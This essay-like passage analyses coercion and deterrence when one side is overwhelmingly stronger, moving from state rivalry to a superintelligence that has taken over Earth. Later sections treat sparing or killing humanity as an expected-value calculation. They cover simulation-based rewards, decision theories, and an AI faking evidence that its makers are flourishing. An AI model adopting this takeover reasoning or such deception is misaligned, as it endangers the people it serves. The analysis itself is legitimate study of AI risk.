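Historical cases rarely show whether a target doubted a threat or a promise, so Cebul and colleagues ran a survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China threatened to pressure American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

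The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam, and had since either kept to the agreement or pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, how likely it was to challenge American forces even if the United States agreed, and how firmly the United States should resist.

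Chinese military superiority made the threat 0.40 points more credible on a five-point scale and the promise 0.18 points less credible. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the promise 0.34 points more credible, had almost no effect on the threat's credibility, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand. China could therefore gain a reputation for restraint without seeming less resolute, contrary to what the Athenians told the Melians.

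Power reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Further analysis suggested that the loss of trust made participants more willing to resist, but not by enough to outweigh their greater fear. The experiment supports the idea that power has a hidden drawback for a coercer, but it doesn't reproduce cases in which that drawback is large enough to make the threat fail. The typical participant thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power could instead increase resistance to a state whose threats everyone already believes.

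The average effects were modest compared with the differences between individuals, and the respondents were ordinary citizens who risked nothing by their answers. The target was the United States, which is not a weak state, and the islands were under Japanese control. A small country deciding whether to surrender its own territory might care much more about the next demand.

The result is still relevant to outsiders because the United States had no part in the scenario's agreement over the Paracels. Participants used China's treatment of Vietnam to predict how it would treat another country. The result doesn't show whether governments do the same, or for how long they remember.

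Vietnam benefits from China's reputation for keeping its bargains as long as China wants to preserve that reputation. The next target benefits less, because the reputation protects only those who comply and makes them more willing to comply. A strong agent might keep its bargains scrupulously to take more without a fight. Athens offered Melos this kind of bargain.

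## What is left of deterrence when one side is overwhelmingly stronger

An agent keeps its bargains to get what others will give it in return. If it can get nearly as much by force, even with everyone against it, a reputation for keeping bargains is worth little to it. Sceptics conclude that deterrence ends once one side is strong enough.

### What others can still withhold

Suppose an agent can seize 10 a period whatever everyone else does, so that its security payoff is 10. Others cannot hold it to an agreement that gives it 6 a period, because it would gain 4 a period by breaking the agreement. Threats don't help, since it gets 10 even if the others do their worst. They may be able to hold it to an agreement that gives it 12, because it would lose 2 a period if they stopped cooperating.

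The stronger agent will keep even this agreement only if it cares enough about later periods. Suppose breaking the agreement gives it 15 at once and then its security payoff of 10 in each later period. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains 3 immediately and loses 2 per period afterward. At a discount factor of 0.8, those losses are worth 8 today, so it keeps the agreement. If its security payoff rises to 11.5, the others can take away only 0.5 a period, worth 2 today, so it breaks the agreement. The agent is overwhelmingly stronger, in the sense defined earlier, when its security payoff is above 11.25.

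The others could offer the agent more to comply. If they raise the agreement's value to 13, the agent with a security payoff of 11.5 gains 2 by breaking it but loses 6, so it complies again. But they can offer only what cooperation produces. If that totals 14 a period, they have nothing to offer an agent that can seize 14 by itself. As the agent grows stronger, the others have to give it more to keep it compliant, until even everything cooperation produces is not enough.

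### The jungle

Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) describes an economy in which strength alone decides who gets what. The model starts from a ranking of agents by strength, which everyone knows, rather than from a list of what each person owns, as in textbook models of exchange. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. In equilibrium, no agent wants anything more that it could take from a weaker agent or from goods nobody holds.

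Such an equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses whatever it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. In one example, two agents divide 1 unit of one good, 2.5 of another and 2 of a third, and each can consume at most 3 units in total. The stronger agent does best with one unit of each good, which leaves the weaker with none of the first good, 1.5 units of the second and 1 of the third.

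The weaker agent has something left only because the stronger one can't consume everything. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without such limits the strongest agent would take all the goods. They defend the limits by arguing that people can consume only so much. They think economists should model the desire for ever greater wealth differently, since people often want wealth for influence or status. These limits don't protect a target if the strong agent always has a use for more.

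Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists. Under standard assumptions it is also unique and *efficient*, which means that no other division would benefit one agent without harming another. Economists often praise markets for this property. Rubinstein asks his lecture audiences to imagine an introductory course at the "University of the Jungle", and uses the parallel to question that praise. He does not recommend the jungle. Efficiency does not protect the weak, since a division that gives one agent everything can also be efficient.

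Deterrence is absent from the jungle model because of the model's assumptions. Stronger agents lose nothing by using force, so weaker agents can't deter robbery by putting up a fight they would lose. Weaker agents also cannot form coalitions, even if two of them could defeat the strongest together. Robbery today has no effect on how much there is to take tomorrow. The model is therefore weak evidence that superior strength ends deterrence in the real world, but it does show that this result depends on these assumptions as well as on unequal strength.

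### How long a hegemony lasts

A power that dominates its region may still face outsiders. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica 2022) examines how such outsiders affect its chances of lasting. In the model, two societies with the same technology each hold one unit of land, and in each society a commercial elite pays a transfer to a military elite. In an *extractive* society, the military elite has more power and receives 1 per unit of land. In an *inclusive* society, the commercial elite has more power and pays a smaller amount, τ. There is a balance of power if each society keeps its own land and a hegemony if one occupies both units.

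In each period one group has a chance to start a conflict. Under a balance of power it can attack the neighbouring society, and under a hegemony the occupied group can rebel. A random shock changes how much the group would gain or lose by acting, and it is usually so unfavourable that the group does not act. If the group does act, attacker and defender each choose how much effort to make. The chance of success depends on their efforts, the quality of fortifications and the strength of outsiders.

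Levine and Modica write η for the strength of outsiders, who can reach the two societies but are hard for them to reach because of geography or superior force. England is the main example, because after about 1400 its navy could intervene on the long coastline of Europe more easily than a continental power could invade England. Strong outsiders make a rebellion against a hegemony more likely to succeed and an attempt at conquest more likely to fail. In the decisive final battle of the American War of Independence, for instance, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet supported 11,000 Americans.

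A numerical example shows why η has such a large effect. Suppose outsiders are weak, so that before the two sides choose their efforts, an attempted conquest has a 50% chance of success and a rebellion has 30%. A military elite gains 1 from success in either case, because conquest raises its transfers from 1 to 2 and liberation raises them from 0 to 1. Attempting conquest is therefore worth 0.2 more than attempting rebellion. In the model, the probability of a favourable shock falls exponentially with its size, at a rate σ, so this small difference greatly affects how often groups act. If σ is 20, attempts at conquest under a balance of power are *e*⁴ (about 55) times as frequent as rebellions under a hegemony, so hegemonies last much longer than balances of power. If stronger outsiders reverse the two chances of success, balances of power last longer instead.

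Levine and Modica prove that as large shocks become rarer, the system spends nearly all its time in one of three states. If outsiders are weak, the state is an extractive hegemony, however good the fortifications are. If outsiders are strong enough, it is a balance of power between two societies, which are both extractive if fortifications are effective, and both inclusive if fortifications are weak and τ is below about 0.38.

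The commercial elite gains nothing from conquest, because the military elite collects the extra transfers, but it has good reason to resist a neighbour that would make it pay more. When walls are strong, defending harder changes little, so this motive hardly affects the outcome. Cannon made walls less protective and a determined defence more valuable.

The theory matched 14 of the 15 periods classified to test it, drawn from the history of India, China and Europe between 202 BC and 1839.

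| Outsiders | Fortifications | Predicted state | Periods that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | Extractive hegemony | 4 of 4 |
| Strong | Strong | Balance between extractive societies | 8 of 9 |
| Strong | Weak | Balance between inclusive societies | 2 of 2 |

The exception is China from 589 to 906, when the Sui and Tang dynasties ruled a united empire despite strong outsiders. China's later history fits better. The Mongols conquered much of Asia in the thirteenth century and settled there, which left fewer people in Mongolia to threaten China. Levine and Modica use this to explain why China, although it had cannon, returned to extractive hegemony after the Song dynasty.

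The match is impressive but rests on few cases and uncertain data. Levine and Modica estimated the strength of outsiders from population figures, which are unreliable for such early periods. Under the least favourable assumptions about the doubtful cases, the theory matched 12 periods. They also used successful past invasions to decide which neighbouring peoples counted as outsiders. Invasions can break up empires, so the measure of outsiders' strength is not fully independent of the outcome it is meant to explain.

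An earlier paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013), measured how common hegemony was. A single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87% of a 1,617-year period, and Persia for 84% of a 1,201-year period. India and post-Roman Europe were the exceptions, and both had outsiders behind strong natural barriers. These outsiders did not need large populations, since England had about 8% of continental Europe's population and Central Asia had about 5% of India's.

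### What the model leaves out

The outsiders in this model make no decisions. Their strength automatically changes the chances of success, but only after one of the two societies has started a conflict. A hegemon therefore cannot buy them off or frighten them, and they cannot wait for one another to act. They reduce *g*, the attacker's expected gain, but never threaten the attacker with later punishment.

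Real outsiders choose which side to help, so a strong outsider is useful to a target only if it wants to stop the aggressor. Levine and Modica note that in the nineteenth century Europeans fought to preserve hegemony in China. Europeans had become strong outsiders to the rest of the world, but they no longer had the reasons that had led earlier outsiders to oppose hegemonies. Levine and Modica therefore do not apply their model to the period after the sixteenth century.

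The groups in the model also look only one period ahead. Levine and Modica defend this assumption by pointing out that good opportunities for conflict are very rare, so even a group that cared about the future would be choosing between a status quo and an alternative that would both last a long time. They argue that a hegemon would not lower its demands to prevent rebellion, because it would permanently give up income to avoid something that hardly ever happens.

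This defence works for land and transfers, but not for reputation. In the model, the chance of each conflict depends on who holds the land now, regardless of how they got it, so nobody learns from a massacre that the hegemon is cruel, or from a generous settlement that it keeps its word. The model can explain why hegemonies often survived when outsiders were weak, but it can't show whether a hegemon that cared about its reputation would have treated its subjects better.

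### Whether dominance discourages opposition

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a sufficiently dominant power discourages others from opposing it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States led every other state in military, economic and technological strength. Wohlforth expected most governments to see that they would lose a contest with it, and so to avoid one. Geography was another obstacle, because the most likely challengers were neighbours of one another in Europe and Asia. Any that armed itself would alarm the states around it long before it could match the United States.

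On this view, superiority can free an agent from restraint even when outsiders can still hurt it. Suppose ten states acting together could inflict a loss of 100 on a dominant power, which would gain 20 from a provocation. The power is not overwhelmingly stronger in the strict sense, because it would be deterred if retaliation were certain. But if it sees only a 10% chance that the ten will act together, its expected loss is 10, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead. Deterrence fails here because *r*, the chance of retaliation, is low, and *r* may stay low because each state expects the others to stay out.

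The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that states can resist a dominant power without confronting its army. They can use diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to delay its plans or make them more expensive. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground forces attack from Turkish territory.

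Outsiders lose much less by soft balancing, such as refusing to cooperate with a military campaign, than by going to war, so they are more likely to do it. The dominant power also loses much less, and the United States invaded Iraq despite it. Such refusals are weak evidence of a general effort to restrain American power, because governments can have other reasons for them. Most Turks opposed the Iraq war, and their representatives could have voted against helping with it whatever they thought about American dominance.

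In his 2025 article *Contra Schelling*, Womack objects to the idea that a stronger state can get its way by threatening enough harm. He compares coercion to gunpowder, whose effect depends on confinement as well as explosive force. A target with other partners is hard to confine. Vietnam has comprehensive strategic partnerships with China, Russia, the United States, India, Japan and Australia, so it can resist pressure from one by turning to the others. China sells less than half as much to the United States as to the rest of Pacific Asia, which limits what American tariffs can achieve.

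Coercion can also damage the coercer's relations with states it never threatened. Sanctions, for example, give uninvolved states a reason to depend less on the country that imposes them. Womack argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have been a strategic mistake even if Russia had quickly taken Kyiv. Finland and Sweden would still have joined NATO, other former Soviet states would have turned away from Russia, and Russia would have become more dependent on China.

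This is a plausible guess about events that did not happen, but the possibility of such losses did not prevent the invasion. According to Womack, Vladimir Putin expected Europe's need for Russian oil to protect Russia from serious economic damage, and expected China and India to ignore sanctions. Interdependence restrains leaders only if they expect the losses to outweigh the gain.

Womack and Wohlforth also disagree about how power is distributed. Wohlforth was writing about a single dominant state, while Womack thinks no state can now exercise hegemonic control. Interdependence lowers an agent's security payoff by making the agent rely on what others supply, so others gain no hold over an agent that can supply itself.

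### Restraint without punishment

Economists have long studied rulers who can rob their subjects without fear of punishment. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the economists' theories to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans. He assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, perhaps to make paperclips.

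In his benchmark case, a government can still punish the system, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The system prefers stealing to trading, but prefers trading to being punished for stealing. It therefore trades if the threat of punishment is credible, meaning that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. For example, if people would lose 4 by punishing, they would punish a theft that lost them 10, so the system would trade instead, but they would tolerate a theft that lost them only 3, so the system would steal. The system could therefore use salami tactics, committing a series of thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing.

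Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory if the rival would take less from them. The local system can either seize everything or *skim*, taking little enough that people stay.

Let *S* be what the system gets at once by seizing everything, and *s* what it gets in each later period after people have moved production away. Let *T* be what it gets in every period by skimming. With a discount factor δ, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The system skims if

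δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 7 and *s* is 4, skimming means giving up 3 now to gain an extra 3 in every later period. The system skims if δ is at least 0.5.

Because the rivals want the zinc for themselves, they protect people without making any sacrifice. In that respect their help is more dependable than retaliation, but it lasts only while they compete. If the rivals agree not to accept newcomers, or if newcomers can't leave again, people lose most of the benefit. The model simply assumes that a rival would take less, though Thompson suggests that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent.

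In the next version, people cannot leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an *encompassing interest* in its prosperity. If the system takes everything, it gets less later because people have less reason or ability to produce. The system therefore compares one large seizure with a moderate tax in every period. The condition is the same as before, except that *T* is now the tax and *s* is what the system can take after output has fallen. People don't need to organise an embargo to threaten the system's future income, as the medieval guilds did with a ruler's, because taking everything reduces that income anyway.

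Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to choose taxation, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived system can still strongly prefer resources now to resources later. If it could double its resources every period by investing what it seized, a unit of zinc next period would be worth only half a unit now, however long it expected to survive. It would also discount the future if it thought a rival might soon displace it.

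In the last version, the system has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no interest in future output. People first choose whether to produce a surplus or just enough to live on. The system would steal any surplus, so they don't produce one. What they have is not worth the effort of stealing, but the system can pay in advance for zinc they haven't yet produced. They deliver it because the system would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

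Suppose trade is worth *E* to the system, and ignoring people is worth *I* because the system can then use its time and energy elsewhere. The system pays in advance if β, the present value of a payoff of 1 at delivery, is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 6 and *I* is 4, β must be at least two thirds. Withholding production in this way is easier to sustain than an embargo, because a merchant could profit by breaking an embargo, while anyone who produced a surplus here would only lose it.

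Thompson calls this the bleakest of his settings for humanity. Yet people get the highest payoff available to them when the system pays in advance, while under the taxing monopolist they lose something in every period. This is because Thompson lets people withhold production from the system that comes only once but gives them no choices under the monopolist. A system that could force people to work would not have to pay them in advance. Thompson accepts that a monopolist might enslave people, but argues that it would still keep them healthy and fed if that made them more productive.

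### Does the worst outcome need three conditions?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient. But his equations don't support treating credible sanctions, exit, and patience as three separate safeguards.

The possibility of leaving protects people from a complete seizure only if the system is patient. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.4, the local system takes everything in the first period even though people can move to a rival. Leaving reduces their later losses but not the first one. If the seizure kills them or destroys what they need to start again, they can't benefit from leaving, and an impatient system that faces no sanctions is enough for catastrophe.

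In the one-time version, however, all three conditions can hold without leading to the worst outcome. A system too impatient to commit resources in advance ignores poor people who produce only enough to live on, so nobody robs them.

A more serious difficulty is that patience protects people only if the system needs them. The models of flight and taxation both assume that *T* is greater than *s*, so the system earns less in later periods if it seizes everything. Suppose instead that machines could run the mines and bring the system 9 a period, while taxing people brings in 7. Seizing everything still yields 10 at once. The system would then choose seizure at any discount factor, because it would get more both now and later.

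If replacing people involves a large loss, a patient system is more willing to do it than an impatient one. At a discount factor of 0.5, taxing people forever is worth 14 and replacing them is worth 19 before subtracting the loss from the change, so the system would accept a loss of up to 5 to replace them. At 0.9, the two values are 70 and 91, and it would accept a loss of up to 21. The patient system takes everything even though it does not meet Thompson's condition of impatience.

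Athens did something similar at Melos. It could collect tribute only if the Melians stayed and worked their land, but after they refused to submit and were defeated, Athens replaced them with its own colonists.

Thompson disputes the claim that a superintelligence would not need people. Even if it were better than people at everything, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power than mining zinc, and it would gain by leaving the mining to people. This *comparative advantage* gives people's work some value, but people also use land, energy and materials. In the example, the system can get 9 a period from these resources without people and only 7 by taxing people, so they are not worth keeping even if replacing them would take some effort.

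A self-sufficient system might not want anything that people own. Thompson thinks such a system would have little reason to rob people but could still harm them as a side effect of its activities. He suggests that people could pay the system to do less damage, following the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain over such harms if making and enforcing an agreement is cheap enough. People would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm.

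People would still need to have something the system wanted. If the system loses 5 a period by reducing the damage, and everything people can offer is worth only 2 to it, it will refuse, however much they are suffering. If it also has a use for the land they live on, it has a reason to remove them.

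## Observers the strong agent cannot see

Even if an agent no longer needs anyone and has nothing to fear from the parties it knows about, its security payoff still depends on what any stronger party it has never met could do to it. Some writers therefore argue that even the strongest known agent should be careful how it treats the weak, in case someone able to punish it learns what it did. They mostly have in mind a superintelligence that has taken control of Earth. The unseen observers might be alien civilisations, AI systems built by aliens, or whoever is running our world as a computer simulation.

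### Why a superintelligence might spare its makers

A superintelligence could be the most powerful agent on Earth and still have equals elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues propose that expanding civilisations are so rare and so young that the light from their expansion has not reached us. In their "grabby aliens" model, humanity appeared early in the universe's history, and rivals are likely to appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model makes disputed assumptions about how typical humanity is and how often civilisations expand. But the argument for restraint doesn't require aliens to exist, as long as the superintelligence can't rule out meeting them.

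Killing everyone is irreversible, whereas a superintelligence that spares people can still kill them later. Suppose it would gain 1 by killing them, but sees a 1% chance that it will later discover it needed them and lose 500. Killing them now brings an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 1, so it does better to wait until it knows more. This reason for restraint ends once it has learned what it wanted to know. The same reasoning may not protect living people at all, because a superintelligence could also preserve what it might need by scanning human brains, storing the scans and killing the people.

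The other reason is reputation. Anyone who later meets the superintelligence will want to know how it treats those it can easily overpower, and what happened to its makers is obvious evidence. If it wiped them out, others may attack it or exclude it from trade and alliances. If its makers are flourishing, it has shown that it can live with weaker parties and plan far ahead. States can earn a similar reputation for restraint by keeping their bargains, but they usually know that other states exist, while the superintelligence may not know whether there is anyone else to meet.

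Restraint might also require giving up very little. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calculated that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, or 45 cents in every billion dollars. He argued that the small size of this loss gives people no good reason to expect mercy. The online essay *Alignment by default* replies that a superintelligence would probably put the chance that it is in a simulation testing whether it spares its makers much higher than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

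### When sparing the target pays

Let *c* be the cost of sparing the target and *L* the loss that a powerful observer could impose. Let *p* be the chance that there is an observer who would punish harm to the target, and *q* the chance that there is one who would punish restraint. As with false accusations, only the difference between the two chances can deter the agent, so sparing the target pays if

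(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Observers make no difference if they would punish the agent whatever it did, or if they don't care what it does. Suppose an observer could take everything the agent has, so that *L* is 1, and that *c* is Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| *p* | *q* | Net gain from sparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Spare |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Harm |
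| 1% | 0.9% | about 0.001 | Spare |
| 0.9% | 1% | about −0.001 | Harm |

In the first row, a one-in-a-billion chance of punishment for killing people is enough to protect humanity. In the last row, the agent thinks that punishment is far more likely, but it kills people anyway because it thinks punishment for sparing them is slightly more likely still. Once *p* and *q* are as large as 1%, the decision depends on which is larger, and what the agent gives up by sparing people hardly matters unless the two probabilities agree to within about one part in 20 million.

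Sparing the Earth may mean losing much more than some sunlight. A superintelligence that turned the whole Earth into a factory could send out probes sooner, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies beyond its reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe is lost to this expansion each year. If aliens are also claiming territory, a year's delay might forfeit as much as one part in a hundred million. Ten years' delay at that rate would raise *c* to 10⁻⁷, so *p* would have to exceed *q* by at least one in ten million instead of about one in two billion.

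### Rewards in a simulation

People might be able to raise *p* themselves. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) pledged to ask any benevolent superintelligence to run many simulations of hostile ones. He credits the idea to R. Nelson, who suggested it in 2007.

A more detailed version of the plan, from 2024, offers rewards. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and together they settle a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI, accurately enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.

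To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or investigates whether its world is real before it changes its code, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

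An AI that takes over the real Earth faces the same choice without knowing that its world is real. Suppose that of every 100 civilisations like ours, 99 lose control of their AI and one keeps control and runs 1,000 simulations of a takeover. There are 1,000 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think it about 91% likely that it is in a simulation. If it spares people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't, so its expected loss is 0.09 planets and its expected gain is 9.1.

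If only one civilisation in a million succeeds, 1,000 simulations are too few. The AI would put the chance that it was simulated at only about 0.1%, and the expected reward would fall to 0.01 planets, far less than the planet it would almost certainly be giving up. The successful civilisation would need to run at least 100,000 simulations or offer bigger rewards. Sceptics think the chance of success may be so small that no civilisation would have the resources to run enough simulations. For example, if humanity's survival now depended on 75 independent coin tosses all coming up heads, the survivors would struggle to buy back even one star. Supporters answer that the AI should consider how often civilisations broadly similar to ours succeed, and that this rate could be far higher than our own chance of success from our present position.

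The plan offers rewards instead of threatening torture, partly for moral reasons and partly because a sophisticated agent might refuse to give in to threats so that nobody gains by making them. Targets that resist strong states to discourage later demands reason in much the same way.

But an AI must also believe that the simulators will keep their promise. In the first example, the successful civilisation gives up 10,000 planets to protect 99 Earths that it will never see. By then it is safe and gains nothing by keeping the promise, so its offer is not credible unless enough of its members care about those other worlds or feel bound by a pledge. A reader objected to Turchin that pleas from people trying to avoid extermination are weak evidence. Turchin replied that a promise to run the simulations is information about what the AI stands to gain. That is true only to the extent that the AI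 expects people to keep the promise.

An AI might also discover that its world is real and then abandon its restraint. The rule about self-modification is meant to prevent this by rewarding only systems that bind themselves before they find out. *Alignment by default* suggests that an AI would refuse to lower its estimate of the chance that it was in a test, because simulators could not trust a system that changed its behaviour once it felt sure it wasn't in one. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes instilling a similar belief directly, by teaching AI systems that a simulator would shut down their world if they harmed humanity. He offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim that such a simulator exists. A system that later stopped believing this might lose its reason for restraint just when it had become most capable.

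### What different decision theories recommend

The observers discussed so far respond to what the superintelligence actually does. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes how distant parties could influence it without ever meeting it. Bostrom uses *cosmic host* for the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might include alien superintelligences, simulators or a god, and he thinks such a host probably exists. Its members may care what happens in regions they can't reach. They can predict how an agent there will behave and base what they do in their own region on that prediction. If the agent cares what happens in their region, it has a reason to take their preferences into account.

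Suppose a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe. A civilisation too far away for it to ever visit will make a million paperclips if it predicts that the superintelligence spares its makers, and none otherwise. The civilisation's predictions are right 90% of the time. The superintelligence would make 1,000 fewer paperclips itself if it spared its makers. Whether it spares them depends on how it makes decisions.

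- *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the superintelligence does can change a prediction made beyond its reach, so it kills people and gains 1,000 paperclips.
- *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If the superintelligence spares people, it can expect 900,000 distant paperclips, compared with 100,000 if it kills them, so it spares them.
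- *Functional decision theory* recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or accurately predicted. The distant civilisation's prediction depends on this output, so the superintelligence spares people.

The causal reasoner is not always the most dangerous of the three. It would spare people if it expected to meet aliens who would retaliate, or if it thought a simulator might reward it, because its conduct would then cause the response. Without that causal connection, it has no reason to spare them once they stop being useful. The evidential reasoner is less predictable. If it believed that ruthless systems usually survive longest, it might treat its own ruthlessness as evidence that it will survive, and kill people even if killing them did nothing to help it survive.

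A functional reasoner may also show restraint because it expects similar systems elsewhere to reach the same decision about their own makers, and it may prefer a universe full of restrained systems because they would be easier to live with. But functional decision theory gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if someone else's behaviour depends on whether it cooperates. If people build a superintelligence without being able to tell whether it will spare them, they would build a murderous one as readily as a merciful one, so it gains nothing from them by being merciful. Systems that cooperate with one another could also agree to ignore their makers.

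A superintelligence may not use functional decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's published report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has won little support among academic philosophers. A causal reasoner would not necessarily adopt the theory to gain other agents' trust, either. In a discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that an agent may commit to acting a certain way where the commitment causes others to predict its behaviour differently, and still refuse to act that way where the commitment has no such effect. Such an agent might deal honestly with every alien it met while ignoring those it could never meet.

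### Who would punish restraint?

The condition for sparing people depends on *q* as much as on *p*, and critics of the simulation argument see no reason to think *q* is smaller than *p*. In the discussion of *Alignment by default*, one critic says a simulator might be testing how well an AI designs a Dyson sphere, how faithfully it pursues its goals, or even how efficiently it gets rid of humanity. Human survival is a very specific outcome, and many possible tests would reward something else. The essay's author answers that people who simulate their own situation presumably want their AI to spare them, while hardly anyone would build a simulation to make sure their AI killed them. In most other tests, the deaths would be a by-product that the AI could avoid while giving up almost nothing.

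A simulator who rewarded total output would deduct only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the prize for the missing sunlight, so this test adds almost nothing to the expected loss from restraint. But in a tournament that rewarded only the most efficient of a million AIs, a tiny waste could lose an AI the whole prize. Restraint is a mistake only if the observer cares strongly about small inefficiencies or objects to mercy itself. This gives some reason to think that *p* is larger than *q*, but it relies on human guesses about the motives of beings nobody has met.

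Those beings could want something different. Bostrom considers the possibility that most members of the cosmic host are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and that such AIs generally end up with the same goal. They might then prefer that humanity lose control of its AI too, because that would produce another AI with their goal. He also warns that prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed agent might not have.

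Many civilisations might want nothing from a newcomer. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) questions Bostrom's assumptions and surveys theories in which advanced civilisations merge into their environment, object ethically to interfering, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Such observers would lower both *p* and *q*. Other things being equal, if only one civilisation in a thousand reacted to how others treat the weak, the difference between *p* and *q* would be a thousand times smaller than if all did. Given Yudkowsky's figure for what the strong agent would give up by sparing the weak, the difference could still be large enough to justify restraint.

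A superintelligence might also refuse to base decisions on such tiny probabilities. An agent that always takes them seriously is open to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets it to do what he wants by promising or threatening something enormous. If a superintelligence ignored every chance below one in a million, it would spare people only if it thought punishment for harming them was more likely than that. It would also ignore a chance that small that people might defeat it.

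### What sparing people would prove

Sparing people is a weak signal of good intentions, because almost any superintelligence could give up the little sunlight that people need, including one that planned to betray everyone it met. Suppose half of all superintelligences are trustworthy and half are ruthless, and both kinds spare their makers because they think someone may be watching. An observer who finds people alive should still put the chance that the superintelligence is ruthless at 50%.

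A superintelligence still has a reason to spare its makers, even though doing so takes few resources. If nearly all superintelligences spare their makers, one that has killed them stands out as either ruthless or reckless, and it could lose trust it would otherwise have had. Sparing them may not win it any trust, and to win more than the others, it would have to give people much more than bare survival.

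Faking evidence is a more serious problem. A superintelligence could kill everyone and fabricate records of a happy population, or control people and make them smile for visitors. If fakes were common and convincing enough, observers would stop asking for evidence. An honest superintelligence could invite inspectors and leave durable records, but *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that distances are so great that outsiders may be able to verify only what happens at the boundary between two civilisations.

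Sparing people would take few resources, which helps discourage the cruder frauds. If a superintelligence could fake a record without using any resources but would lose everything if exposed, even a one-in-a-billion chance of exposure would be worse for it than giving up the sunlight people need, so it would do better to tell the truth. This reasoning does less to protect how well people live. A small captive population would be genuine evidence of survival, and observers might never learn what its members had lost. The prospect of unseen observers therefore protects people's existence better than their freedom.

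Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that advanced AIs may not need to judge each other by their past behaviour. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to understand, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. If this works, a superintelligence that had killed its makers could still prove that it would honour its next agreement. Defenders of the argument for restraint reply that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger exposes its weaknesses, and that a more advanced stranger might show it a convincing fake mind. It can offer its treatment of its makers as evidence without exposing itself in this way.

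Reliable inspection would make sparing people less valuable as a signal, but it would also make past killings harder to conceal, which raises *d*, the chance of being identified. The superintelligence would therefore have less to fear from observers who care only about its future behaviour, and more from any who punish past crimes.

### Targets that are dangerous

The argument also assumes that people pose little danger to the superintelligence, but they might build a rival or help an alien civilisation against it. If sparing them carries a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss from restraint rises to about 10⁻⁶ of the total, more than 2,000 times the value of the sunlight.

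A superintelligence could reduce this risk by letting people live but preventing them from building another AI. One in secure control might do this with little effort, but one still fighting for control might not. It might attack whole countries to win faster, then spare the survivors once they no longer threatened it. Greater strength can therefore make the weak safer in this respect, although known outsiders then have less power to protect them.

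### Reasons to hide or to strike first

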